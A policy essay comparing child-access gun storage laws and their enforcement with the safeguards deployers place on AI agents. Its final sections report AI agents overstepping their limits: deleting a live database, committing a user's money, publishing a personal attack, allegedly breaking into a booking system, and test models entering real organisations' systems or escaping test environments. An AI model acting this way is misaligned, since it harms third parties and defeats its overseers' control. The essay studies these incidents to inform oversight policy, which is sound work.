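Washington State comes closest. It asked about gun storage in six years between 2013 and 2022, and in 2019 it began allowing prosecution when someone barred from having guns gets an unsecured one and causes harm with it. *Household Firearm Storage Practices* (Conrick, Banks, et al., 2025) found that the share of gun households with every gun locked and unloaded rose from 34.9% to 48.8%. Among American gun owners with children, the same measure rose faster, by 15 points in six years compared with Washington's 14 points in nine. The comparison is rough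 because the groups differ, but it gives no sign that the law sped up the increase. The odds of secure storage also grew at almost the same rate in Washington homes with and without children. The study was not designed to evaluate the law, and state agencies were running storage campaigns over the same period.

These surveys also all rely on what people report about their own guns. Many people give the answer they think they ought to give, which survey researchers call social desirability bias, so unsafe storage is probably more common than reported. This bias would matter little for comparing states if it were constant, but a CAP law can increase it. An owner who knows that leaving a loaded gun out is illegal has an extra reason to deny doing so, which could make the law appear to improve storage when it had only changed what owners reported. Low awareness of the law limits this problem,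 but it also limits the law's real effect.

Estimates of how people store guns vary a good deal with who answers and how. In Oliphant and colleagues' sample of owners, nearly a third kept a gun loaded and unlocked. In the 2024 federal survey, which covers any adult in the household, the figure was 17.0% across ten states, according to *Perceived neighborhood safety and firearm secure storage*. Adults who don't own the guns tend to overestimate how safely the owner keeps them. *Firearm Storage Behaviors* (Friar, Merrill-Francis and colleagues, 2024) also found that in eight states, between 3.6% and 12.0% of people refused to tell the federal survey whether there was a gun at home.

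The federal questions also miss unloaded guns that are left unlocked. In the wording quoted in *Social Drivers of Health and Firearm Storage Practices*, only people who report a loaded gun are asked whether it is also unlocked. Someone with an unloaded pistol in an open drawer, next to a box of ammunition, therefore falls into the safest group. Most CAP laws are about locks, but the survey behind the most favourable result can't show whether owners lock their unloaded guns.

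### Locked guns that teenagers can reach

Locking a gun away doesn't always keep it from a teenager. *Parent and Adolescent Reports of Adolescent Access to Household Firearms* (Salhi, Azrael and Miller, 2021) surveyed 280 pairs of parents and children aged 13 to 17 in homes with guns, and asked the teenagers how long they would need to get and load a gun. A third said less than five minutes. Of the teenagers whose parent reported that every gun was locked, 23.7% still said less than five minutes, and another 11.7% said less than an hour.

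Parents were often unaware that their children might be able to get to a gun. About 70% of parents said their child could not do so without an adult's help, but more than a third of those parents had a child who said they could within an hour. *Parental Firearm Storage and Their Teens' Perceived Firearm Access in US Households* (Hastings, Carter and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a separate sample of 487 parent-teen pairs. When parents said that all their guns were locked and unloaded, 36.3% of the teenagers believed they could get one and load it.

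Both studies recorded what teenagers believed without testing whether they could open the safe. Some teenagers were probably boasting, and others may have been able to get to a gun only because a parent had exaggerated how well the guns were locked up. But a teenager who has watched a parent enter a code for years may well know it. The samples of homes with every gun locked were also small, so the true share could be far from a quarter.

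Locks still helped. In homes with at least one unlocked gun, 45.0% of adolescents reported access within five minutes, nearly twice the share in homes where every gun was locked. But Hastings and colleagues found that once a parent left one gun unlocked, leaving more unlocked made no difference to whether the teenager reported access. So an owner who locks up the rifles but keeps an unlocked pistol by the bed may gain very little.

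The same could hold for an AI agent's permissions. If an agent can delete a database through one forgotten password, limits on all its other tools do little to restrain it. This is an inference from teenagers to software, but it suggests that a duty would be weak if adding any one safeguard satisfied it.

### Why deaths seem to have fallen more than storage changed

The storage surveys and the mortality studies can be compared with a rough calculation. Suppose that CAP laws caused the whole 4.8-point gap that Lu and Berg found, and that each of those households went from having a loaded, unlocked gun to locking up everything. Salhi and colleagues found that 59.4% of adolescents in the first kind of home could reach a loaded gun within five minutes, against 23.7% in the second. The share of all adolescents in gun homes with such quick access would then fall by

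0.048 × (59.4 − 23.7) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

from a starting point of 33.9%, a reduction of about 5%. If gun suicides fell in proportion, there would be 5% fewer of them. This is close to the 5% to 8% that MacAllister and colleagues estimated after correcting for bias, and well short of the original 13%.

A 13% reduction by the same route would require about 12 in every 100 gun-owning households with children to change their habits. In states without a CAP law, only 11.8% of these households reported having a loaded, unlocked gun in the federal survey. Other surveys put the share higher, up to 26% among gun owners with teenagers, so a 13% reduction isn't impossible. It would mean that the laws had changed the habits of between half and all of the careless owners, most of whom had probably never heard of the laws. The inputs are shaky, particularly the 59.4%, which comes from 43 homes, but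 the calculation gives a sense of scale.

The simplest explanation for the discrepancy is that studies have overstated the number of deaths averted. Miller and colleagues draw this conclusion from their storage results, and MacAllister and colleagues say their corrected estimates agree with the surveys of storage and awareness. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the studies overlap. Matthew Miller of Northeastern University co-wrote both papers, the awareness study and the study of adolescents' access, and three of those four used the same 2019 survey. Still, the criticism of the mortality estimates is based on data about suicides by other methods, which did not come from that survey.

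Another possibility is that few owners changed their habits, but those who did lived in the most dangerous homes. A new law might prompt a parent worried about a depressed son to buy a safe, and that purchase could matter more than many in homes where nobody was at risk. The available evidence mostly counts against this explanation. Oliphant and colleagues found the association in the least vulnerable counties, although a county's poverty is a poor measure of danger in a particular home. Parents who wrongly believe their child can't reach the gun have no reason to think the law concerns them, and parents who recognise the danger may have already acted. In *Impact of cable lock distribution on firearm securement*, Ketabchi, Gittelman and colleagues (2024) found that among families who brought a child to a Cincinnati emergency department for a psychiatric evaluation, more than 80% said they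 already locked up every gun. They also cite research showing that nearly 80% of children who die by suicide were not receiving mental health treatment, so in many of the homes at greatest risk, nobody has noticed the danger.

A law could also work through people other than the owner. Paediatricians might raise storage at check-ups, gun shops might display more safes, and locking up guns might come to be expected of responsible owners. Owners could then change their habits without hearing of the law, which would explain the low awareness. It would not explain why storage looks similar in states with and without the laws, unless the new habits spread across state lines. This may have happened. The mortality studies mostly cover the 1980s to the 2010s, whereas the storage surveys date from 2019 onwards, after years of improvement nationwide. If the early laws put their states ahead and the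 others later caught up, these surveys would miss the effect, but no one has the data to check whether that happened.

Surveys of gun owners also leave out anyone who responded to a law by getting rid of their guns. In the Cincinnati study, between 12% and 18% of the families who answered a follow-up survey had removed guns from the home within a month of counselling. Those families were in crisis, and a law would surely lead far fewer people to do this, but a survey of owners would miss the improvement among those who did.

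Finally, the storage measures may be too poor to detect a real change. Careless or mistaken answers blur the difference between states and make an effective law look weaker. A law can also look more effective than it is if owners misreport how they store their guns to avoid admitting an offence. Nobody knows which error is larger. The surveys are consistent with a small effect on storage, and with it a small effect on deaths, but they are hard to reconcile with the 13%.

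### Free locks and publicity

Michigan has tried harder than most states to tell gun owners about its storage law. Since passing the law, the state has distributed about 110,600 free gun locks, more than half of them since February 2025, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *MDHHS emphasizes firearm safety, education on anniversary of secure storage law* (2026). Schools must also tell parents about the law and about safe storage. The department has not published figures on whether owners now store their guns differently. Everytown hopes that press coverage of prosecutions will also raise awareness.

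Some small studies suggest that handing out storage devices helps. In *Receptivity of providing firearm safety storage devices to parents*, health workers at a community event gave parents lock boxes or trigger locks and taught them about storage. Four weeks later, the share who said all their guns were locked and unloaded had risen from 39% to 76%. The study had no comparison group, and only about half of the parents answered the second survey, presumably the more conscientious ones. The percentages also do not match the counts printed beside them, 126 of 240 parents and 81 of 121, which give a much smaller rise, from 53% to 67%.

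The Cincinnati study, a controlled trial, found no benefit from free locks. Ketabchi and colleagues gave 200 parents and other caregivers the same counselling on keeping guns and medicines away from a child at risk, and gave half of them two cable locks as well. A month later, 98.5% of those given locks and 97.1% of the others said that every gun was secured. But the trial had little chance of finding a difference. The team had chosen a sample large enough to detect a 30-point gap, and no gap that large was possible because more than 80% of families already locked everything at the start. Both groups received counselling, so the trial can't show how much it achieved.

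The kind of lock probably matters more than the number distributed. Michigan gives out cable locks, which owners thread through the gun and fasten with a padlock. In *Survey of Firearm Storage Practices and Preferences Among Parents and Caregivers*, only 36.3% of people who owned a cable lock always used it, compared with about 73% of those with a lock box that opens by push-button or fingerprint. Some of that gap must be due to the kind of person who buys a lock box. Cable locks are also easy to use incorrectly. *US Residents' Recognition of Proper Use of Firearm Cable Locks* found that only 67.0% of gun owners could recognise a cable lock in correct use.

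Convenience matters because many owners want a gun they can reach in an emergency. In a national survey that Friar and colleagues cite, 43% of owners said concern about home defence influenced how they stored their guns. If deployers of AI agents behave similarly, they will keep safeguards that let an agent work at full speed, such as a backup that runs unnoticed, and neglect those that interrupt it, such as an approval step every few minutes.

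## How often were the laws enforced, and did that matter?

When a child in Michigan accidentally shoots someone with an unsecured gun, prosecutors usually charge an adult. They seldom learn about the far larger number of adults who leave a gun out and have no accident, so unsafe storage is very unlikely to be punished. Research on deterrence suggests that a law enforced this way will have little effect on behaviour. Some studies found that the laws worked better with tougher penalties, but much of that evidence comes from one state.

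### The chance of punishment and its size

Since the eighteenth-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, theorists of deterrence, the prevention of offences through the threat of punishment, have distinguished the certainty of a punishment from its severity. According to the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, the evidence that certainty deters is much stronger than the evidence that severity does. Florida's courts treat offenders more harshly from the day they turn 18, but their criminal records showed no detectable drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more, though its cost probably far exceeded its benefit. By contrast, when police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime spots in a randomised experiment, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

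The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that someone detects the offence, a prosecutor charges it, and a court convicts and passes sentence. Nagin finds that almost all the evidence for deterrence concerns the probability of getting caught, perhaps because people can lose their reputation or job after an arrest whatever the court decides.

Storage laws are weakest at this first step. In Nagin's view, police deter crime mainly by being visible before it happens, but they don't patrol inside homes, where many guns are kept. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Leaving a pistol in a nightstand is more like fraud than robbery because it happens out of sight.

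People can only respond to the risk they believe they face. In *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence*, Barnum, Nagin and Pogarsky tested whether such beliefs are realistic. They showed 1,919 American adults videos filmed from the driver's seat of a speeding car and asked how likely the police were to pull the driver over. Answers to the same video ranged from 0% to 100%, but the average rose with speed, from 22% at 76 miles per hour to about 40% at 86 for a car keeping pace with traffic. The average was also close to that of 123 state troopers who watched the same videos. People who thought a stop was more likely were less willing to speed.

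Drivers see police cars and get tickets, but most gun owners have probably never met anyone prosecuted under a storage law. Beliefs about less familiar punishments may be much less accurate. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* compared people's rankings of punishment risks with the actual levels in different counties and found that the two did not match. Since fewer than four in ten owners in states with a CAP law knew it existed, owners could easily miss a change in the number of prosecutions.

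Some criminologists doubt that research can separate the certainty of punishment from its severity. Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, point out that every punishment has some level of both, and suggest that severity might matter only once certainty passes a threshold. For gun storage, this supports much the same advice as Nagin's review, because a longer maximum sentence would add little while the chance of being caught stays so low.

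A bigger problem in applying this research is that most of it concerns deliberate offences. A father who has forgotten about the pistol on top of the cabinet isn't weighing his chances of arrest. A law could still make him think about the pistol beforehand, but publicity would probably be more effective at this than a heavier sentence.

### What happened in Michigan

Everytown's Michigan study is the most detailed recent account of how prosecutors use one of these laws. It covers the 34 accidental shootings by children from 13 February 2024, when the storage law took effect, to the end of 2025. These shootings killed four people and wounded 30. Nearly half of the shooters were five or younger, and about seven in ten victims had shot themselves.

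Media reports showed charges under the storage law in 23 of the 34 cases, or 68%. The true share may be higher, because Everytown found no coverage of the charging decision in eight cases. Among the other 26, prosecutors charged someone in 23, or 88%. They charged 28 adults in all, 17 of them parents of the shooter.

Practice seemed to vary a good deal between counties, which elect their own prosecutors. Reports showed a charge after every shooting in only five of the 13 counties that had any. Everytown found no reports about charges in four others. Some of this variation may mean little, because most counties had few cases. Wayne County, which includes Detroit, had 12 of the shootings, and the other 12 counties had 22 between them. In a county with one or two cases, a single decision can determine whether the prosecutor looks strict or lenient.

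By the end of January 2026, 22 of the 28 adults had been convicted, all after pleading guilty or no contest. One case was still open, and courts had dismissed five. Three of the five arose from the death of a 2-year-old and were dismissed after a police investigator couldn't attend a hearing. In another, a 13-year-old had shot himself after slipping on ice, and witnesses testified that his adult sister had taken the gun out of a locked safe and given it to him to scare off coyotes. The court dismissed that case soon afterwards, which is how an exemption for locked guns should work.

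Most sentences were far below the maximum, which is 15 years in prison when a child's shot kills someone. Of the 19 people whose sentences Everytown could find, 17 received probation, most commonly for two years, and two went to prison. One was a father whose 2-year-old daughter wounded herself the day after the law took effect. He received 10.8 to 25 years, but he was a felon who could not legally have a gun, and his plea also covered child abuse and lying to police. The other was a grandfather whose 6-year-old grandson killed a 5-year-old cousin with a loaded shotgun. He received 3.2 to 15 years for the storage offence.

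Twenty of the 28 defendants were Black, but the data can't show whether prosecutors treated Black and white gun owners differently. Everytown knew the race of the responsible adults in 21 shootings, and prosecutors brought charges in all 21. They brought charges in only two of the 13 shootings where race was unknown. Researchers probably learned people's race mainly because prosecutors had charged them, so there are no uncharged owners of known race to compare them with. An older Atlanta Journal-Constitution review of 42 child shootings in Georgia gives more reason for concern about unequal treatment. It reported charges in roughly half of the completed investigations, but in 70% of those where the victim and the gun owner were Black.

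Michigan's charging rate looks high next to earlier national figures. The Associated Press and the USA TODAY Network examined 152 accidents from 2014 to 2016 in which a child under 12 died by their own shot or another child's. About half led to a criminal charge, according to CBS News. Anderson and colleagues note that parents with a felony record were almost always charged. *Justice is haphazard after kids' gun deaths*, by Fenn and Sergent, reports that of 50 people convicted, slightly fewer than half got probation and the rest were typically locked up for about four years. Those sentences were heavier than Michigan's, probably because every case involved a death.

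One would expect prosecutors to file fewer charges when the victim survives, so Michigan's higher rate suggests that a specific storage offence made them more willing to act. But the two sets of cases come from different years, and the national reporters counted charges of any kind. Local attitudes seem to matter too. Associated Press (2017) found that North Carolina prosecuted adults more often than South Carolina, although it had one fewer death. According to the Concord Monitor, some prosecutors told the reporters that charging a bereaved parent may not teach others to be careful and can take a parent away from the surviving children.

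### Did prosecutions reduce shootings in Michigan?

Accidental shootings by children in Michigan fell from 25 in 2024 to 10 in 2025, the law's first full year. This 60% fall is weak evidence that the law worked, though Everytown calls it encouraging and says it reinforces the law's significance. The 2024 total was a record, and all but one of that year's shootings happened after the law took effect. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the state does (regression to the mean).

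Michigan averaged 16 of these shootings a year from 2015 to 2025, or about 176 in total, and 35 of them happened in 2024 and 2025. That is 17.5 a year in the two years when the law was in force, compared with a little under 16 in the nine years before. If shootings occurred at random at a steady average of 16 a year, about one year in 13 would have ten or fewer. The low figure for 2025 could be partly an effect of the law, perhaps delayed while owners heard about the first prosecutions, but it could easily be chance.

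The count also comes from press reports, so a change in news coverage could look like a change in shootings. Everytown wants researchers to examine media coverage as a possible cause, along with prevention programmes and storage habits. A comparison with neighbouring states over the same years would help separate the law's effect from a regional or national trend.

Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that 7% of American children live with a loaded, unlocked gun. That would be about 148,000 of Michigan's roughly 2.1 million children, or 74,000 homes if each has two children. The 23 shootings that led to charges work out to about 12 a year, so each of these homes had roughly a one in 6,000 chance per year of an accidental shooting that led to a storage charge. Prosecutors also charged adults in other situations, such as when a child took a gun to school, but even if those cases made charges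 five times as common, the yearly chance of a charge would still be less than one in a thousand.

A gun owner will probably face charges if their child shoots someone, but leaving a pistol unlocked on any given night carries almost no legal risk.

### Felony penalties and the Florida effect

The best evidence that the severity of the penalty matters comes from early studies of felony laws, which allow prison sentences of more than a year. *State Gun Safe Storage Laws and Child Mortality Due to Firearms* (Cummings, Grossman and colleagues, 1997) found that accidental gun deaths of children under 15 fell by 23% in the 12 states that had passed CAP laws. They fell by 41% in California, Connecticut and Florida, which allowed felony charges. In the other nine states, deaths were 14% higher than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deaths had not been unusually high in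 the two years before the laws, which suggests that the overall fall was not just regression to the mean.

Webster and Starnes (2000), in *Reexamining the association between child access prevention gun laws*, added three years of data and three more states. They estimated that deaths fell 17% overall, but nearly all of the decline came from Florida, where deaths fell 51%. The other 14 states had no significant change, individually or combined. This weakens the argument for felony penalties, because California and Connecticut had them as well as Florida. A real effect could go undetected in a state as small as Connecticut, but not in California. Hepburn and colleagues (2006), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on unintentional child firearm fatalities*, used data up to 2000 and found significant declines in both Florida and California, and a larger effect where felony charges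 were possible.

Florida's law differed from the others in timing as well as penalty. It passed in 1989, before any of the others in these studies, and as a new kind of law it probably attracted more news coverage than later ones. Cummings and colleagues warned that other characteristics of the felony states might explain the gap. Because there were only three such states and Florida dominated the result, the studies can't separate the effect of a felony charge from the effects of whatever else was happening in Florida.

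Data on non-fatal injuries suggest the opposite. *The Effect of Child Access Prevention Laws on Non-Fatal Gun Injuries* (DeSimone and Markowitz, 2005) used hospital records from 11 states between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the laws reduced these injuries by 30% to 40%. Excluding Florida reduced the overall effect by about a quarter, and also excluding California made little further difference, so most of the estimated effect remained in states where the maximum penalty was a misdemeanour.

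However, most of the estimated benefit goes to adults, which raises the same doubt as the all-age death rates. The estimates imply that the laws prevented 829 gun injuries in ten states in 2001, 756 of them to adults. DeSimone and Markowitz found no matching fall in knife assaults, but something other than the laws probably produced some of the apparent benefit.

RAND suggested in 2020 that states consider making child access to a gun a felony, according to The Trace (2020). In *When Johnny Gets Your Gun*, Licitra (1991) had criticised Florida's felony law, soon after it passed, as "of questionable deterrent value". Michigan's experience partly supports that criticism, since its law carried a 15-year maximum but led mostly to probation. If felony laws do work better, it may be because they get more attention from the police and the press, not because owners compare maximum sentences.

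### Prosecuting the parents of school shooters

The heaviest punishments have not depended on storage laws. In November 2021, a 15-year-old shot 11 people at Oxford High School in Michigan, killing four, with a handgun his father had bought for him days earlier and left unsecured. Michigan had no storage law then, so prosecutors charged his parents, James and Jennifer Crumbley, with involuntary manslaughter. Separate juries convicted them in early 2024, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison. Georgia also had no storage law when prosecutors there charged Colin Gray, the father of the suspect in the September 2024 shooting at Apalachee High School, with second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter.

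A storage law doesn't guarantee a charge. In 2018 a 17-year-old killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in Texas with his father's shotgun and revolver. Texas had a child access prevention (CAP) law, but it covered only children under 17, so the family was not liable under it.

The Crumbley case received enormous publicity, which may have reached gun owners who had never heard of a storage law, but it is unclear whether any of them changed their habits. Any such change may not last. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) found that being arrested immediately raised people's estimate of the risk of another arrest, but that the effect faded with time. The effect of news about a stranger's conviction would presumably fade faster. The facts of the case were also extreme, and a parent who doesn't think of his son as a potential killer may not see it as a warning.

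### Punishing the injury or the unlocked gun

Lawmakers can make punishment more likely by making unsafe storage itself an offence, even if no child fires the gun. The Trace reports that prosecutors in Massachusetts can charge an owner if a child could gain access to the gun. Research described in the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* linked such laws to 59% fewer accidental gun deaths among children. *Preventable tragedies* also found the lowest shooting rates under the strictest laws, but its models did not account for enforcement, so they can't show whether prosecutions contributed to the difference.

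Laws that punish unsafe storage only after an injury are easier to enforce, because the shooting brings the police to the house and the fact that a child fired the gun is good evidence that it was within reach. However, liability then depends on luck. A law that applies before anyone is hurt avoids this in principle, but police still learn of violations mostly when something goes wrong, so it may add little to the actual risk of punishment if nobody checks for compliance. It could still help by giving owners a simpler rule, since "lock it whenever you aren't carrying it" doesn't require them to guess whether a child might visit.

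Checking how people store guns at home before anything went wrong would be hard in the United States. Under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need consent or a warrant to search a home, and a warrant for a criminal search requires probable cause, or good reason to expect evidence of an offence there. Courts have let housing inspectors obtain warrants without suspecting a particular address, so routine storage checks might be legal, but a legislature would have to create the scheme and defend it in court. Inspectors would also need to know which homes had guns, and most states have no gun register. British police can look at an applicant's gun cabinet because people there need a certificate before they can own most guns. An American state would probably need a similar licensing system first, which would be a much bigger political step than a storage law.

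To find unsecured guns without inspections, the state depends on people who already have a reason to be in the house or talk to the child. Officers may notice a gun while answering another call, and a teacher may hear about one. A child welfare case can also begin without a shooting. In *Social workers' determination of when children's access or potential access*, the vast majority of responding social workers judged that a child's potential access to a loaded, unsecured gun amounted to neglect. These routes mainly reach families that police and social workers already visit, and miss careless owners who have no contact with either.

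As with gun storage laws, lawmakers would have to decide what triggers a duty on AI deployers. If the duty applied only after damage, a careless deployer's chance of a penalty could never exceed its chance of a serious incident. The chance of an incident may be much higher for an AI agent than for a gun in a drawer, and an agent's permissions are easier to inspect than gun storage in a home. Both points are inferences, however, and depend on someone knowing that the agent is there.

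## What safeguards do deployers of AI agents use today?

Most deployers of AI agents seem to use some safeguard, but many drop the ones that interrupt the agent's work. The best data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on its user's computer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), about 80% of nearly a million sampled actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). There is much less evidence about deployers who aren't programmers.

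### Six safeguards and what they cost

Narrow permissions might let an agent read a calendar but not change it, or work in one folder instead of on the whole disk. Someone has to work out in advance what access the job needs, and if they allow too little, the agent gets stuck until a person grants more.

Isolation, which limits what an agent can reach, makes a big difference for OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people run on their own devices and connect to their messaging accounts. According to Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) in *Agents of Chaos*, an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can by default reach every file, password and service. They ran their own agents on separate virtual machines (simulated computers) so they could choose what to share. Setup was slow and often failed, though much of the trouble came from email accounts and buggy tools, not from the isolation. Isolation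 also makes an agent less useful, since a person has to check its work and move it to the live system.

An approval step probably takes the most time of the six safeguards, because a person has to be available and the agent sits idle until they answer. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who replaced manual approval with an automated check ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic published that figure while promoting the automated check, and the most productive users may have adopted it first, so the true effect of manual approval on output could be smaller.

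Logs take little effort to keep, but reviewing them is slow because an agent that works all night can produce more text than anyone will read. Backups need storage space and some setup, then run automatically. They can restore a deleted file but can't reverse a sent email or a payment.

A stop control helps only if somebody is watching the agent, and using it can leave a task half done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on some business platforms, deployers can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so they can't stop one faulty agent without losing the useful ones.

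### How often do people let agents act alone?

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Almost half of those using the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect.

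Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A high approval rate is partly to be expected, because most requests concern harmless commands. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do consider a question when it is rare and important. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command planted among routine ones.

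Experienced users still do some supervision. They interrupt the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more attention. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, whereas users who have turned off approval requests can stop it only by interrupting.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones, and falls back to manual approval if it blocks too many in a row. In late October the company said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. A developer can change how many deployers supervise their agents without any of them deciding to. A law that required a person to approve each action would have preserved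 a practice that most users had stopped taking seriously.

The million sampled actions give a broader picture because they come from thousands of customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models. Of these actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are hardest to foresee, than for the simplest (87%).

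These percentages have several weaknesses. Claude itself classified the actions, without access to safeguards that customers had built elsewhere in their systems. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, and agents that act often are overrepresented. Having "at least one" safeguard also doesn't show that an agent is well protected, since an agent with one restricted tool may have ten unrestricted ones.

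These data don't cover firms that use other companies' models. According to Staufer and colleagues, McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in the summer of 2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. That figure measures adoption, so it doesn't show what safeguards, if any, those firms use.

### What the products provide

Deployers cannot easily use safeguards that their product doesn't offer. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products.

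| What the public documents describe | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no stop option | 4 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| An isolated environment | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| No protective limits of any kind | 9 |

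Some of these products probably have safeguards that their developers haven't described. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections. But a deployer who reads the same documents won't know about those safeguards either, and so can't switch them on.

Platforms for building business agents mostly leave safeguards to the customer. Seven of the 13 in the index describe optional limits but no isolation. In HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to automate sales and marketing, new agents need approval for actions by default. But agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, offered no easy way to intervene once a task had begun.

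Coding agents also have very different default settings. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, contrasts OpenCode with OpenAI's Codex. OpenCode has no operating-system isolation, and by default its agent may do anything inside the project folder. It asks permission only in a few situations, such as before reaching outside the folder or reading files that usually hold passwords. The study describes Codex's defaults as the opposite. Two equally careless companies could therefore have different safeguards because their programmers downloaded different tools. OpenCode's developers have since built a second version of the permission system that refuses whatever the user hasn't allowed.

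### Personal agents exposed to the internet

Individual deployers' behaviour is hard to observe, but internet scans reveal some of it. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its developers advise anyone who needs remote access to use a protected connection. Many people ignore this advice. On 31 January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys found 21,639 OpenClaw agents reachable from the public internet (*OpenClaw in the Wild*).

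Later counts were much higher. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu (2026) reports more than 135,000 for 12 February in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, cites around 500,000 for late March. OpenClaw was spreading fast in those weeks, but some of the increase must come from the way researchers counted, because Constantinescu notes that the 135,000 figure was a sharp jump from counts published the same day.

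Most of the reachable agents that Censys found still required an access token, a kind of password for software, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. SecurityScorecard rated 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable. Of the half million in March, about 15,000, or 3%, could be taken over directly by known methods. The two percentages presumably reflect different definitions of danger.

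The scans can't show what share of OpenClaw owners are careless, because owners who followed the advice don't appear in them and nobody seems to know how many agents there are in total. One advantage of the scans over the gun storage surveys is that they record what people did rather than what they say they did.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a study of security reports about the AI agent OpenClaw, found that access control failures were the largest category, at 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified. These failures included permissive defaults and agents that exceeded their permissions. One user had connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. People who file security reports are not typical owners, so the percentage applies to the reports and not to all agents.

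### Which safeguards were missing?

Publicised accidents show where custody broke down, but not how often it does. PocketOS, the company that lost its customer database in nine seconds, lacked several safeguards. The agent was working in a staging environment, which should have kept its mistakes away from live data. But its access tokens had permissions broad enough to reach the live system, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway, which hosted the data, let a single command delete a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

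PocketOS could have kept another backup elsewhere and given the agent narrower access. Railway would have had to add the missing confirmation step, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put much of the blame on Railway. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted some of the rental businesses that use PocketOS, according to *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A custodial duty on PocketOS would have covered the backups and the access tokens, but not Railway's design.

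In another case, which *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells from a New York Times report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A stop control wouldn't have helped, because he was asleep. A rule that the agent must ask before committing any money would have prevented the loss, with a delay of a few hours.

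An agent can harm people who aren't using it. In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had allowed it to write blog posts and reportedly did not read this one before it appeared. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. Requiring the operator's approval before publishing would have stopped the first incident. Preventing the second required limiting what the agent could do to other people's systems, which is harder for an amateur to set up.

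### Careful organisations fail too

AI companies have made similar mistakes, though they know more about the dangers of agents than almost any other deployer. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability by asking it to break into fictional companies' computers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had instead entered the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

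Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew the machines were online. Anthropic was a deployer here as well as a developer, since it had put the agents to work and was responsible for what they could access.

Isolation failed, and the other safeguards that might have caught the failure were missing. Nobody had properly checked the internet connections before the tests, and nobody monitored the tests live. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". It had logs, but it didn't search them thoroughly until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic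 managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident from January, which staff found in August. Anthropic then used software to scan roughly 481 million records, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. That search found no further cases as serious. The company believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, but it also faults the models for acting recklessly and discounting signs that their targets were real.

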